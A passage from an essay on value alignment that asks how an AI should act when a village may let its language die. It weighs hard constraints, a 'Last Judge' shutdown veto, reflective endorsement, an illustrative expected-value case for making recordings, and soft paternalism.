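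A designer could protect the language itself with such a limit, but its effect would depend on the wording. If the rule only forbids the AI to help end a language, the parents can still stop speaking it without the AI's help, and the language dies anyway. If the rule requires the language to survive, the AI has to work against the parents. Two such rules could also conflict, for instance if children had time to learn only one of two endangered languages. *Position* reserves its limits for matters that an external benchmark can settle, and counting a language's speakers doesn't settle how many there should be. The paper treats comparable disputes, such as growth against conservation, as trade-offs that people may reasonably settle in different ways.

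Yudkowsky would allow a different kind of veto. Before the AI starts work, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or shut the project down, but not change it. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." This veto would hardly ever save a language, because to save one the judge would have to give up everything else the AI could do.

A representative like the Whanganui River's guardians at least has to argue in public. If the whole village disagreed with her and she changed no minds, she would probably lose, and she should. In the divided village she would be a useful ally for the three households, but she might also put her own view ahead of theirs. They might want their children to mix the two languages freely, while she defended a purer form that only the grandparents speak.

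The best answer to the teacher is to include the language only if people would endorse it on reflection, because then the designer doesn't choose the good. Arbital compares this approach to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise, but they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. The comparison is less reassuring for values, because reflection may not lead everyone to the same answer.

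Arbital's rule of leaving disputed matters alone works better for pizza toppings than for languages, because if seven households stop speaking the language, the other three may soon have too few people to speak it with. Arbital's advice for helping two people who want different juices may be more useful here. It suggests looking for a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind. Bilingual schooling could be such a compromise if it put very little burden on the seven households.

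A designer acting on her own authority could defend the last two methods much more easily than the first two. A community that openly adopted a weight for its own language, and could later repeal it, could defend that weight more easily than she could. But the unanimous village doesn't want to adopt such a weight, so this wouldn't help there.

### Keeping the language recoverable

A less demanding policy is to keep options open, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a language has value of its own. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this where it couldn't predict what humanity would decide, and the parents can't predict what their descendants will want either.

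Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the descendants will want the language. Good recordings, a grammar and a set of lessons would cost 2 units now and be worth 20 to the descendants if they wanted it. Keeping the whole village speaking it would cost 30 and be worth 50 to them. The expected net benefits are

$$20q - 2 \quad\text{for the recordings, and}\quad 50q - 30 \quad\text{for keeping it spoken}$$

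The recordings are worth making if $q$ is above 10%. Keeping the language spoken is better than making recordings only if $q$ is above about 93%. These numbers are invented, but recordings will do well whenever they are cheap and preserve a fair part of what the descendants might want. The calculation counts only benefits to people, so it contains no holistic term.

Most of the objectors could accept this. The mother can still raise her children as she likes. A political liberal can endorse the policy too, since you can want later generations to have a choice without thinking they should choose the language.

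The same reasoning could justify a short delay before the last chance disappears. Gerald Dworkin illustrates "soft" paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him, we may stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, but if he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. An AI could check that the parents know a shared nursery is possible, and that reviving a language from recordings is very hard. If they still want to let the language go, a soft paternalist would let them.

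The case for keeping options open has limits. The probability $q$ depends partly on the decision, since people seldom miss a language they have never heard. Some of the losses from preservation are also irreversible. For example, a girl who spends her school years on the old language and misses her chance of a city job can't get those years back.

On this argument, the language also has value only because somebody might choose it. If an AI could establish that no one would ever want it again, $q$ would be zero, and even the recordings would waste 2 units. Someone who believes in holistic goods would still want people to speak the language.
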